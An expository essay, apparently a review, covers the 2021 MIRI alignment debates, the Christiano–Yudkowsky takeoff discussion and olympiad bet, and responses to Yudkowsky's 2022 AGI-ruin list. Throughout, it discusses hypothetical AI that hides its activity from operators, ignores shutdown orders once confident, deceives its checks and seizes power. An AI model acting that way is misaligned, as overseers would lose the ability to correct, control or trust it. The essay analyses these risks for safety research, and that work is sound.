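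Yudkowsky replied that even a simple goal requires complicated behavior because reality is complicated. A capable agent can work out that behavior from the goal, he argued, but a rulebook with the same effect would need an unmanageable number of instructions of the form "if you observe this, do that". Like the commenters of 2018, he also pointed to evolution, and he expected training for obedience to produce something that merely coincided with obedience during training. Ngo responded that evolution could hardly have made human ancestors aim at genetic fitness, since they had no concept of it, whereas an AI could have a concept of obedience. Yudkowsky granted that gradient descent and evolution are very different, but he still expected hard optimization to miss its target.

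A related proposal is to give the AI goals about the plan instead of the world. In Ngo's words, its primary aim would be "producing plans with certain properties" that aren't only outcomes, such as deferring to its user. Yudkowsky replied that minds with this or other constraints are possible but hard to get. He thought the added property tends to interfere with whatever makes the planning effective, so the first AGI that people manage to build will probably lack it. Ngo countered that humans depart from ideal planning in many ways, depending partly on the culture that raised them, and that early AGI might depart from it in ways that its trainers chose. Yudkowsky thought such departures were already fading in people like John von Neumann, and that a pivotal act needed abilities well above the human level.

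#### Coordination

Ngo's last alternative was to use AI to address the political problem. AI might help monitor every AGI project, so that the United States and China could cooperate without each fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. It might also produce arguments and demonstrations frightening enough to make world leaders slow AGI development. Yudkowsky said that effective monitoring was politically unrealistic, and that an AI able to produce sufficiently compelling arguments would be a superhuman manipulator, about the worst kind of system to have to align.

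In the third session, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about how governments had behaved in the past. Yudkowsky took the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow as roughly the upper limit of cooperation. He thought the single most likely outcome was that governments would do nothing in advance, as with the 2007 mortgage crisis. He cited American regulators who stopped hospitals from using their own Covid tests. Ngo replied that one could equally conclude from this that governments will restrict new technology at colossal expense to avoid small risks, and that many countries had imposed lockdowns of unprecedented severity. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't foreseen the lockdowns. Ngo was objecting that Yudkowsky picked the pessimistic reading each time, not forecasting that governments would cope. We can't tell from one pandemic which reading is right. Ngo also said he knew less about geopolitics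 than about cognition and found it more sensitive to discuss in public, so his optimism probably rested on it more than is clear from the logs.

### Whether the abstractions can bear the weight

The most heated part of the third session was about method. Ngo thought that in his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had relied too much on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself to be more capable, then uses the new capability to redesign itself again. Ngo's reason was that deep learning had later produced powerful systems without it. He suspected Yudkowsky of making the same mistake with consequentialism, by trusting one very general idea and neglecting everything else that would shape early AGI.

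Yudkowsky agreed that he had made a mistake in 2008, but described it as making a correct argument about the wrong subject. His claim about recursive self-improvement concerned how far AI could go once it was already capable, and he still believed it. He had missed that AI could first advance quickly by the duller method of using far more computing power. Ngo answered that Yudkowsky had also assumed that nothing else would make recursive self-improvement less relevant, and that this assumption made the argument incorrect. "Sure," Yudkowsky replied, adding that he had learned to state such assumptions aloud.

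That concession applies to consequentialism too. Some surprise might make it matter less than Yudkowsky expects. He called such surprises "miracles", which Ngo had understood to mean events with negligible probability. Yudkowsky meant events that people should prepare to exploit, though he put the chance of being saved by one below 10%, largely because nobody was ready to take advantage of it. Ngo then said he was much less sure how far they disagreed about AI cognition.

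Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed more sharply over evidence. The formal version of Yudkowsky's idea is expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs each possible outcome by how likely it is and how much the agent wants it. Ngo argued that a theory this deep should have made surprising predictions that came true, because people easily overrate theories that fit what they already know. Yudkowsky answered that the theory predicts that people want some things more than others, and that when a regulation stops people from making money, they will look for a way around it. He argued that such predictions seem worthless only because everyone already knew them, and compared them to the evolutionary prediction that humans enjoy sex, which is obvious but would be inexplicable if evolution hadn't shaped the mind.

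Yudkowsky later wrote in the public comments that Ngo was treating a mathematical tool as if it were an empirical theory like Newton's. He argued that we don't judge calculus by whether it leads to the discovery of a planet, and that the right question is how we know that a particular real thing resembles the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was well defined, since he couldn't see inside Yudkowsky's head. He said predictions, like bets, would help him tell a precise idea from an evocative metaphor.

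Yudkowsky is right that no experiment could refute a theorem about consistent choice. But the theorem doesn't show that training will produce a consistent chooser, and it is reasonable for Ngo to ask for a way to test that claim. Yudkowsky did offer some testable predictions. He expected that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems would value outcomes by degrees, weigh possibilities and divide its resources accordingly. He also didn't think anyone could get an AI to make two strawberries identical down to the cells and put them on a plate without the world ending. The first prediction would be a useful test well before a catastrophe, if the two men could agree on how to measure those traits.

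Yudkowsky said repeatedly that talking doesn't convey the idea. He thought people need to work through exercises, such as MIRI's off-switch problem, and see each attempt fail, but he didn't know which exercises to set. Any deep idea may have to be learned this way, but readers who can't do the exercises and have no predictions to check can judge this one only by how well it seems to explain things or by how much they trust Yudkowsky.

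### What Shah's exchange adds

In November Shah sent Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary for his newsletter, and MIRI published the corrections and the conversation that followed. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* comes closer than the earlier sessions to testing whether an outsider could state MIRI's view.

Shah's draft summarized Yudkowsky's argument in four steps. First, AI will improve until someone destroys the world or performs a pivotal act. Second, either one requires consequentialist planning. Third, developers select AI for impressive results, which produces such planning without determining the AI's goals, and most goals give an AI reason to seek power. Fourth, none of the known remedies works. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument", in line with his preface, and to the claim that catastrophe would follow "unless" people found a way to constrain the AI's goals.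 He preferred "by default" because he didn't want to rule out other solutions. He also objected to calling it "plausible" that safe AI could do alignment research, a word Shah had taken from Yudkowsky's own phrase about "more plausible" miracles. Ngo corrected the draft's account of his own views. He hadn't meant only narrow AI, and he thought plenty of people would use even narrow systems in ways that could destroy the world.

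Shah agreed that high-impact plans need consequentialist reasoning. He was more optimistic because he thought Ngo's measures might work up to the level of intelligence a pivotal act requires, the reasoning might be directed at good enough goals without much effort, and there would be some coordination. He also expected AI's patterns to become less shallow gradually, while he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

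#### Making the help concrete

Yudkowsky suspected that optimists stayed hopeful by thinking about AI in the abstract. They could picture an AI that designs nanotechnology when asked whether it would be powerful, then switch to one that gives a mathematician a hint when asked whether it would be safe. He challenged Shah to say what a safe AI would do for alignment research. Shah suggested an AI that gives readable names to the parts of a neural network, one that rewrites the network as a program people can follow, and one that searches for inputs on which another AI behaves badly.

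Yudkowsky said he had thought of many such ideas and would like to test them. If 5% of them worked, trying 60 would yield three. But he expected better tools for reading a network to mostly provide stronger evidence that it was planning to kill people, and its makers still wouldn't know how to change it. Shah pointed out that the third idea does change the system, because engineers can train on the bad inputs. By then the two agreed about what the AI would be doing but still disagreed about whether that kind of help could be enough.

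#### Why capability might generalise further than alignment

Shah next proposed training an AI on human judgements in situations where it is too weak to do harm, such as replying to messages online, and hoping that what it learned would carry over to dangerous situations. He wasn't confident that this would be safe or that it would be unsafe. Yudkowsky answered that a situation in which an AI can perform a pivotal act is radically unlike anything in that training. Shah returned to the car example, pointing out that Yudkowsky wouldn't accept that training on blue cars guarantees bad driving in red ones, and asked why good behavior should fail to carry over. Yudkowsky replied that he expected "the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail".

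Soares gave the clearest reason for expecting this difference. He argued that the same patterns of effective thinking help with every problem an AI faces and have a simple mathematical core, so training constantly reinforces them. Human values, in his view, have no such core and aren't needed to solve problems, so training shapes them only indirectly. Shah doubted that the connection was so indirect, because text on the internet is full of human values and training on human feedback is not far removed from them.

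Soares's point explains why capability may have an advantage over alignment, but it doesn't show that alignment is almost certain to fail. An AI could learn both and carry both over to new situations. Whether it does depends on how simple the intended goal is for a network that already understands people, and neither side could measure that.

#### Two misunderstandings that they cleared up

Shah had offered cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as a counterexample to the claim that corrigibility is unnatural. In CIRL, an AI is unsure what it should maximise and treats human behavior as evidence about it. Such an AI asks questions and avoids irreversible actions because it is a good planner. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that it does so only while it is uncertain. They argued that once it has learned enough it will ignore a shutdown order, and that if its starting assumptions were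 wrong, it will have settled on the wrong goal. Soares's check was whether an agent still accepts correction when it is old and strong, and a CIRL agent does so only when it is young and weak. MIRI wanted corrigibility as protection against mistakes in the design. Shah realised that he had been thinking of corrigibility as a way to find the right goal, and said that the distinction was new to him.

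Shah had also taken Yudkowsky to mean that any plan powerful enough to build nanomachines is dangerous, whoever made it. He asked whether a more intelligent Yudkowsky could write a plan to help an alien civilisation while accepting its corrections. Yudkowsky, returning to his example of baby-eating aliens, said he could but wouldn't want to. Soares added that having a powerful optimizer that produced only such corrigible plans would mostly solve the problem, and that the hard part was aiming the optimizer. Shah now understood Yudkowsky to mean that reading a plan gives little protection against a hostile planner, which is a narrower claim and easier to defend.

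Soares then asked Shah to try an ideological Turing test on what problems would remain if people knew which goal to give an AI. Shah answered that they would still have to make the AI care about it. They couldn't train on the goal directly, and even if they could, the AI might learn something that matched it only in training. Rivalry between developers, unreadable networks and a short warning period would make this harder. Soares judged the answer "passable" but said Shah had omitted the point that a first serious failure kills everyone. This was the nearest anyone came to passing such a test in these logs, and Shah, who regularly summarized alignment research, needed two days of conversation to produce it.

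#### What they still couldn't explain

Shah said he was most confused by Yudkowsky's confidence. He could agree that guaranteeing safety required solving each problem, but not that leaving one unsolved meant near-certain death. Yudkowsky compared AI to rocketry, where the forces are so large that a mistake about the design almost never makes the rocket work better than expected. He thought optimistic researchers were like founders before their first failed company, except that nobody would survive the first AI failure to learn from it.

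Shah then suggested that the crux might be whether experiments on AI that people can still control reveal much about AI that they can't. If they reveal almost nothing, Yudkowsky's confidence makes sense. Yudkowsky didn't go that far. He said that early failures teach something, but that the researchers who failed to build AI in a summer in the 1950s learned only that it was harder than they had hoped, not how to build it the following year.

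Ngo had ended his own sessions in a similar position. At the end of the third, he and Yudkowsky discussed whether to continue, and Ngo suspected that the format was reaching diminishing returns. He had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views but hadn't changed his mind much. He expected to move toward them after more thought, though probably not most of the way, and noted that a surprising amount now seemed to depend on takeoff speed. In the closing question session, he concluded that more debate would run into the same differences, and that it would be more useful to take on Yudkowsky's perspective and try to rederive his view.

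## The 2021 conversation between Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff speed, and the bet that followed

Christiano set out his view of takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. MIRI's researchers disagreed but for a long time published no full reply. One of them explained in the discussion of *any rebuttals of christiano and ai impacts on takeoff speeds* that other work had come first and that their silence didn't mean agreement. On 14 September 2021, at Ngo's request, Yudkowsky typed his objections to the essay section by section in a Discord channel. Christiano joined him that evening, and they argued past midnight. After MIRI (2021) published the log on 22 November, they continued in the comments, where they finally found something to bet on.

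### Why a worse version should come first

Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year. In 2021 output was growing by 3 to 4% a year, a rate that doubles it in about twenty years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so under his prediction people would see AI transforming the economy before the most powerful systems arrived.

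His reason was that many developers compete to profit from AI. If one of them can raise enough money to train a system that could take over the world, he argued, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much, trained a system that would only transform the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. Somebody would therefore have done so. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano applied this argument to "foom", Yudkowsky's word for very rapid recursive self-improvement. He said that if one system could foom in a day, another could have done it in a month several years earlier and would have got there first.

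He gave a simplified model of takeoff a week later, when Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the discussion. (Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had written a long forecast of when transformative AI would arrive.) In this model, AI's output doubles once a year while humans do the research. When AI takes over the research, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. If the times kept halving, all the remaining doublings together would take, in months,

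$$6+3+1.5+\dots=12.$$

Yudkowsky's main expectation was that growth would stay near 5% a year until everybody suddenly died.

### Small differences with large effects

Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would exist before each better one. He denied that it would have only a slightly smaller effect on the world. An hour before physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, they had a pile of uranium that almost worked and produced next to no power. A chain reaction depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average. If that number is $k$, then after $n$ rounds the total has changed by a factor of $k^n$:

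$$0.999^{10{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{22{,}000},\qquad 1.001^{10{,}000}\approx 22{,}000.$$

The two values of $k$ differ by only 0.002, but one reaction dies out and the other explodes. Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI to cross a similar threshold.

Yudkowsky saw other thresholds in the AI's surroundings. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. A car that drives itself in 99% of situations is worth almost nothing to most buyers. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day but then had to wait for permission to sell it, so faster design would help little. He thought AI might therefore become very capable while the economy hardly changed, until one system could bypass the regulators.

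Yudkowsky's most frequent example was human evolution. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but have had less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it didn't add very many between chimpanzees and humans. He concluded that a small addition to an ape's brain can bring a huge range of new abilities at once.

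Yudkowsky also doubted that investors would already be funding the right method. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane at the edge of a large industry that was spending its money on other ways to travel. As Yudkowsky described it, Christiano's view rules out anyone spending $1 billion on the method that leads to AGI before others have spent $100 million on it. This would be true if everyone knew in advance which method mattered, but Yudkowsky thought that people developing new technology in the past usually hadn't known.

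### Christiano's replies, and the case of Go

Christiano had already answered the example from evolution in his essay. He argued that evolution didn't select apes for usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should improve more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that humans still show what a small change in design can do, whatever evolution selected for. He is right that such designs are possible, but that doesn't tell us whether engineers will reach one in a single step or after years of selling weaker versions.

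Christiano expected AI to resemble computers, cars, solar panels and nearly everything else people have built. Aeroplanes mattered little until people had greatly improved them, and by then there was an aeroplane industry. He accepted that the atomic bomb came closer to Yudkowsky's picture than almost anything else. But it took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. He thought atomic bombs would have needed several more years and tens of billions more dollars to become a significantly cheaper way to cause destruction.

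Their best data came from Go. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five. Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero was about five years ahead of the trend, then settled on roughly ten after working through the figures. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen the measure after the fact to make the jump look small. Christiano answered that the graph of the older trend dated from 2014.

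Christiano attributed this large jump of ten years to a lack of earlier investment, since individual programmers had written the best programs until a large laboratory took an interest. He expected such jumps to stop once companies had invested trillions of dollars in a technology. The example therefore supports Yudkowsky's view of neglected fields. How relevant it is to AGI depends on whether the decisive method will also be neglected.

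### What Cotra and Shulman added

Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky was less committed to a very sudden jump than he seemed. He had said that the rise from below human ability to far above it might take anywhere from two hours to a couple of years. Christiano expected roughly a couple of years and ruled out two hours. Both agreed that an AI needing two years for that rise would exist before one needing two hours. They disagreed about whether the slower AI would come more than two years earlier, giving it time to finish before the faster one existed.

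Christiano guessed that the time an AI needs would halve about once a year. Two years is 8,760 times as long as two hours, and

$$\log_2 8{,}760\approx 13.1,$$

so the slower system would appear about 13 years before the faster one. Yudkowsky expected no such smooth curve. In Cotra's summary, he thought the time would drop from infinity to something quite short, while Christiano thought it would drop to something long and then keep falling. This is the most precise statement of the disagreement in the logs. It is hard to test, because Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 wouldn't foom however long it ran, so they had no measured point from which to start the curve.

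Cotra also asked what would follow if human brains differed from chimpanzee brains mainly in size. Yudkowsky said that would be a very different world, in which intelligence was less frightening. But he thought large dinosaurs should then have become intelligent first, because a bigger brain would have been a relatively smaller burden for them, and that elephants, whose brains weigh three or four times as much as ours, should have followed. Christiano replied that chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever, so whatever makes humans special must have been developing before the two lines split. Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky had argued that algorithms improved somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, which doesn't show that anything major changed between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky apologised for answering a different question.

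*Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* returned to the example of elephants. Carl Shulman, another researcher on the future of AI, cited claims that intelligence correlates with success at about 0.6 or more in jobs such as science and medicine but only about 0.2 in simple manual work. An animal that grazes or has no hands would presumably gain even less from being cleverer, which would help to explain why evolution didn't make elephants as intelligent as people. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument, though it doesn't show that size is the main difference between chimpanzees and us. Shulman also listed many industries that could adopt AI widely with little trouble from regulators.

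### Why they couldn't find a near-term disagreement

Yudkowsky kept saying that AlphaGo and GPT-3 had surprised people who reasoned as Christiano did. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky could claim this only if his own view made better predictions. Christiano offered to bet on benchmark scores, wages, the size of any industry, the income from OpenAI's programming model Codex, or anything else Yudkowsky chose. Christiano and colleagues spent much of 21 September looking for a suitable bet but didn't settle on one.

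One difficulty was that both men forecast the next few years by extending trends. On many questions Yudkowsky would also have accepted the estimates of superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting tournaments. They had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and he hadn't disagreed. He expected some trends to break upwards but couldn't say which, so he would have had to bet on a collection of them. Christiano was willing to do that if they could find a way to count the breaks.

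Yudkowsky's most distinctive predictions also concerned the last stage before catastrophe. Christiano thought that world output would very probably grow by 10% in at least one year before any such catastrophe. If Yudkowsky had bet against this, he couldn't have won until the world ended. Christiano suggested that Codex's income might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a massive leap within two.

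Being that uncertain is reasonable, but if almost no outcome would have surprised someone, we shouldn't give them much credit for predicting the one that occurs. Christiano made the same point when he said he could accept having no testable disagreement, as long as neither side then claimed a better record.

Yudkowsky and Christiano each named possible later developments that would favor the other's view. Yudkowsky said that if Tesla were preparing to build a factory that could make complete copies of itself, "we're clearly in the Paulverse". He would also start to see weak evidence for Christiano once spending on a single AGI project passed $50 billion. Christiano would see evidence for the "Eliezerverse" if AI looked very capable but added little value, if the AI industry grew slowly, or if performance suddenly rose well above the curve that relates it to model size.

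### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In the November comments, Yudkowsky suggested he might be more hopeful than Christiano about AI that proves theorems. They turned to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which secondary-school students attempt six hard problems over two days. Christiano at first gave AI about a 1% chance of winning gold in 2024, and less than 4% by the end of 2025. When another commenter mentioned that the Metaculus forecast was about 8% by 2025, Yudkowsky said his own was at least 16%. Christiano then found from past contests that four solved problems are sometimes enough for gold, and raised his estimate.

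Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out two separate predictions:

- An AI built before the contest wins a gold medal in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this less than 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%.
- An AI solves the hardest problem in one of those years under the same conditions. Christiano gave this less than 4%, and Yudkowsky gave no number.

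For the bet, the hardest problem was number 6, unless number 6 was geometry, or number 3 was combinatorics and number 6 was algebra. In either case, it was number 3. Christiano and Yudkowsky staked what Christiano called epistemic credit rather than money.

Christiano separated winning a gold medal from solving the hardest problem because a gold can depend on luck in which problems are set. Some kinds of problem, including most geometry, are much easier for computers than for people. One commenter, who had won an IMO silver medal, thought a specialised program might have solved five of the six problems in 2015 without being close to solving the remaining one.

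OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal results in July 2025. The deadline had caused some confusion because both men had at first spoken of the end of 2025. Christiano explained in a note on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that by the time he settled on 8%, he was using the stricter requirement that the AI exist before the contest. Traders had also argued about whether a newer model could win by solving the previous year's problems. Under the market's rules, it was enough for either man to acknowledge success. The market resolved to yes after Christiano did so, and Yudkowsky won the bet.

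Christiano had given less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, and this did not happen. By their makers' accounts, both systems solved the first five problems in 2025 but failed on the sixth, a combinatorics problem that counted as the hardest. In 2024, DeepMind's systems had reached the silver-medal standard and solved number 6, which very few contestants managed. But because number 6 was algebra that year and number 3 was combinatorics, number 3 counted as the hardest under the prediction, and the systems didn't solve it. DeepMind's systems also took longer than the contest allows. The 2026 contest falls outside both predictions.

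### How far the result should move a reader

Suppose a reader had thought Christiano and Yudkowsky equally likely to have the better model of AI. The gold medal should change those odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{Yudkowsky}\mid\text{gold})}{P(\text{Christiano}\mid\text{gold})}=\frac{0.16}{0.08}\times\frac{1}{1}=2.$$

The reader should now give Yudkowsky's model a probability of about 67%. If no AI had won gold, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.84/0.92, and that probability would have fallen only to about 48%. Christiano described the result as one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds.

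That is probably too much, because the calculation treats each number as a careful deduction from a theory, and neither man had thought about the question for long. One commenter would have multiplied the odds by only about 1.05, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much. He also suspected that most people who work in deep learning would have given more than 16%. People with no particular opinion about takeoff could have beaten both men, so the win doesn't specifically support Yudkowsky's theory.

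The AI's failure to solve one of the six problems matters as well. Christiano had said that if an AI won gold, there was perhaps a 20% chance that it would solve all six, and he guessed that Yudkowsky might say 50%. If that guess was right, Christiano gave a gold medal with a problem unsolved a probability of 0.08 × 0.8, or 6.4%, and Yudkowsky gave it 0.16 × 0.5, or 8%. The result then shifts the odds toward Yudkowsky by a factor of only 1.25, which moves a reader who started at 50% to about 56%. Yudkowsky never adopted the 50% figure, so we can't say exactly how much credit either of them should get for this part.

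Christiano had also written in advance how an AI gold medal would change his views. He might raise the chance of a hard (very abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%, and the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. The changes would be somewhat smaller if AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened. He warned that the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

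### Fast progress and sudden progress

Progress is fast if ability rises a lot in a given time, and discontinuous if ability rises much further in one step than anyone would have expected from earlier progress. For example, an ability that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year without any jump, while one that stays flat for ten years and then doubles overnight has jumped but has grown slowly over the decade as a whole.

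The olympiad results came sooner than Christiano expected, but they weren't a confident success for Yudkowsky's forecast, since his probability was also well below 50%. AI also reached silver a year before gold, so a weaker version did come first. A commenter on the bet recalled that people used to confuse distant AI with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. Someone can decide that AI is closer and still expect a smooth takeoff.

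Christiano's forecast of rapidly rising investment has held up well. In 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other equipment. Yudkowsky's $50 billion threshold was for a single AGI project, so that total doesn't show whether anyone has crossed it. It does rule out slow growth in the AI industry, which Christiano would have taken as evidence for Yudkowsky's view. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so Christiano's main prediction remains untested.

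Christiano's narrower prediction about Nvidia did badly. He expected competitors to erode the large markup it charged on AI chips, and its shares to fall behind those of other companies that benefit from AI. Nvidia instead became the most valuable company in the world. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that a lasting markup of that size looked "pretty un-Paul-ish". If one firm can stay so far ahead while its rivals spend heavily, investment may not close gaps between AI developers as quickly as Christiano's argument requires.

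Some researchers already thought in 2021 that the record supported Christiano on important points. Ngo told Yudkowsky that Christiano had a pretty strong argument that AI would advance substantially before it began to redesign itself. Yudkowsky said that events such as AlphaZero had changed his mind a lot, but that he didn't remember Christiano's arguments doing so. He also granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for the view of Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, which seemed to him close to Christiano's.

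Whether GPT-3 was a jump depends on the measure. In the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano's conversation, Matthew Barnett plotted how well successive language models predicted a standard body of text. GPT-3 was above the trend by only a year or two of ordinary progress. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that this score had nothing to do with GPT-3's importance, which was that it showed larger models would keep improving when most people had expected them to stop.

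Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern that smooth curves leave out what people most want to know. He wrote that someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets might know which score goes with which ability, but we have seen it happen only here. A commenter answered that researchers also test models on particular tasks, and that performance on most of them should rise fairly smoothly as prediction improves, with possible exceptions such as arithmetic. If dangerous abilities are among the exceptions, developers could follow a smooth curve for years without knowing when one would appear.

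## The 2022 lists of agreements and disagreements, and the 2025 book debate

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He wrote that he had repeatedly failed to produce a well-organised version, partly because each reader wanted a different hope answered first. His bar for success was low, since he would have accepted an AGI that carried out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. As he had told Ngo, he didn't think the problem was impossible in principle.

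In the first nine items, Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI could overwhelm humanity and that several groups would soon be able to build one, so somebody would have to use a dangerous AI safely. The next 27 are reasons he expects known ways of training, inspecting and confining such an AI to fail. In the last seven, he criticises the research field, which he thought mostly avoided the hard problems.

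Christiano replied later that month with his own numbered list, starting with his agreements. He agreed that AI could deliberately and irreversibly take power from humanity, that this could happen soon and without any prior consensus about the danger, and that much safety research didn't address the main difficulties. He then listed 27 disagreements, mostly without arguing for them, so readers could see where he and Yudkowsky differed but often had to work out why.

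### Eight responses from DeepMind

Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team also rated each of Yudkowsky's items, giving their own views rather than DeepMind's. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist there, ran the survey and published it in August 2022 as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. It is included in the collection *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022), and she discussed it in the interview *Victoria Krakovna on AGI ruin*.

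Krakovna sorted 29 of the 43 items into three groups:

| Response | Number of items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 9 | An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over; corrigibility is anti-natural |
| Most disagreement | 4 | A pivotal act is necessary; nobody has a plan |
| Most controversial | 16 | The world can't cooperate to avoid AGI; capabilities generalise further than alignment |

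The survey doesn't show who gave which rating, and it sorts each item's ratings from agreement to disagreement. Readers therefore can't tell whether a few people accepted nearly the whole list or different people accepted different parts.

The ratings also combine two questions, whether a statement is true and how much danger it implies. Respondents often agreed with a statement but thought it implied less danger than Yudkowsky did. For example, the team largely agreed that corrigibility runs against consequentialist reasoning, but it hoped to build corrigible systems anyway by limiting how consequentialist the AI is. One respondent accepted Yudkowsky's statement about corrigibility but rejected what they took to be his further view, that everything tends towards pure consequentialism. The "agree" rating doesn't show this central disagreement. Krakovna later wished that someone would repeat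 the survey with separate scores for the two questions.

About a year later, Krakovna expected that the team's overall pattern still held, perhaps with somewhat more disagreement, though she hadn't repeated the survey. Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there is no particularly compelling argument that AI will end up misaligned by default. He thought the existing arguments made misalignment plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it.

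### What people can learn before the critical try

Yudkowsky wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that is intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. Christiano's first disagreement was that Yudkowsky often slid from this claim to a much stronger one, that nobody can learn about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano accepted the first claim but rejected the second, arguing that researchers can study small-scale versions of alignment failures and set themselves tests that today's methods don't pass. He thought the real trouble was that nothing forces developers to wait for the results, which makes the institutional problem much harder but not so much the scientific one.

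Two DeepMind respondents mostly agreed with Yudkowsky's item but called it misleading and pointed to Christiano's reply. Another noted that if "dangerous" means that a failure causes extinction, the item is true by definition.

Yudkowsky had in fact allowed that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. His argument was that this information would leave out too much. Take an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its operators. If we know nothing else about when the alignment problems of superintelligence appear, we might guess that this one comes about halfway through the sequence. Around half of the problems would then show up only after AI had begun to hide things. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, but they would have to foresee every dangerous one, reproduce it in the laboratory, and find a solution that still works on the real thing. If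 there were ten such problems, and researchers had an independent 90% chance of managing all of this for each, they would succeed with all ten only about a third of the time:

$$0.9^{10}\approx0.35.$$

That calculation is too pessimistic if one solution addresses several problems, or if people can survive some mistakes. DeepMind respondents expected to find useful examples in weaker systems, such as an AI that tampers with its own reward. Yudkowsky had already argued against one version of this hope. He expected that training an AI not to seize power in a toy setting would only patch its behavior, and that the patches would almost certainly fail in a superintelligence. Laboratory results can't easily test this prediction, because it is about what happens outside the laboratory.

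*Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, published that April, argues that nobody needs a method that works on both GPT-3 and GPT-5.4, because developers only have to get safely from each model to the next. One commenter compared this to protecting a house from a thief whom the owner makes smarter after every attempt, so that each new lock helps only for a while. Another thought that Anthropic's checks depended heavily on its models being unable to hide misalignment, and that this inability was becoming less certain. Moving in small steps answers Yudkowsky's point about a sudden leap only as long as developers can trust their checks on the latest model.

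### Help from AI that is not yet dangerous

Christiano also thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong about how useful AI would become before it was catastrophically dangerous. He expected AI to suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose changes, at first in small ways. He argued that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research, so self-improving AI wouldn't simply leave alignment research behind. He granted that this wouldn't solve the alignment problem by itself.

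A simple model shows how much this gains. Suppose people working alone would need $A$ years to solve alignment and $C$ years to build a lethal AI. If AI multiplies the speed of alignment research by $a$ and the speed of capabilities research by $c$, alignment comes first only if

$$\frac{A}{a}<\frac{C}{c},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{a}{c}>\frac{A}{C}.$$

With $A=10$ and $C=6$, making both alignment and capabilities research five times faster leaves alignment 0.8 years late instead of four. To finish first, alignment research must speed up more than 1.67 times as much as capabilities research. Christiano's reply therefore weakens the argument that rapid self-improvement makes catastrophe inevitable, but if alignment research starts out behind, AI must also be better at alignment work than at making AI more powerful, or people must direct more of its effort to alignment.

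Yudkowsky doubted that people could safely use what such an AI produced. He wrote that no output is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for humans to check, because if humans fully understood an AI's plans in some field, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field. One DeepMind respondent objected that checking an answer is easier than finding it, which is plainly true of mathematical proofs. Yudkowsky's counterexample was an air conditioner. Someone from the thirteenth century could study the correct design and still not see why cold air comes out, because the machine uses laws of physics that they don't know. Alignment research probably includes some work that can be checked as a proof can and some that can't, and this disagreement depends on how much of it is the first kind.

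In her later review, Krakovna thought that AI's ability to deceive lagged slightly behind its usefulness for alignment. She mentioned AI that writes tests or critiques, and experiments in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. She warned that the order could change. In April 2026, *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* pointed out that developers already used AI heavily in AI research without having seen the sharp jump in capability that Yudkowsky expected. A commenter replied that this was unsurprising while humans still had to guide most of the work.

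### Whether anyone needs a pivotal act

Christiano called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He thought aligned AI could reduce the danger in many ways, none of which would have to be decisive on its own. For example, it could contribute to alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and take up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

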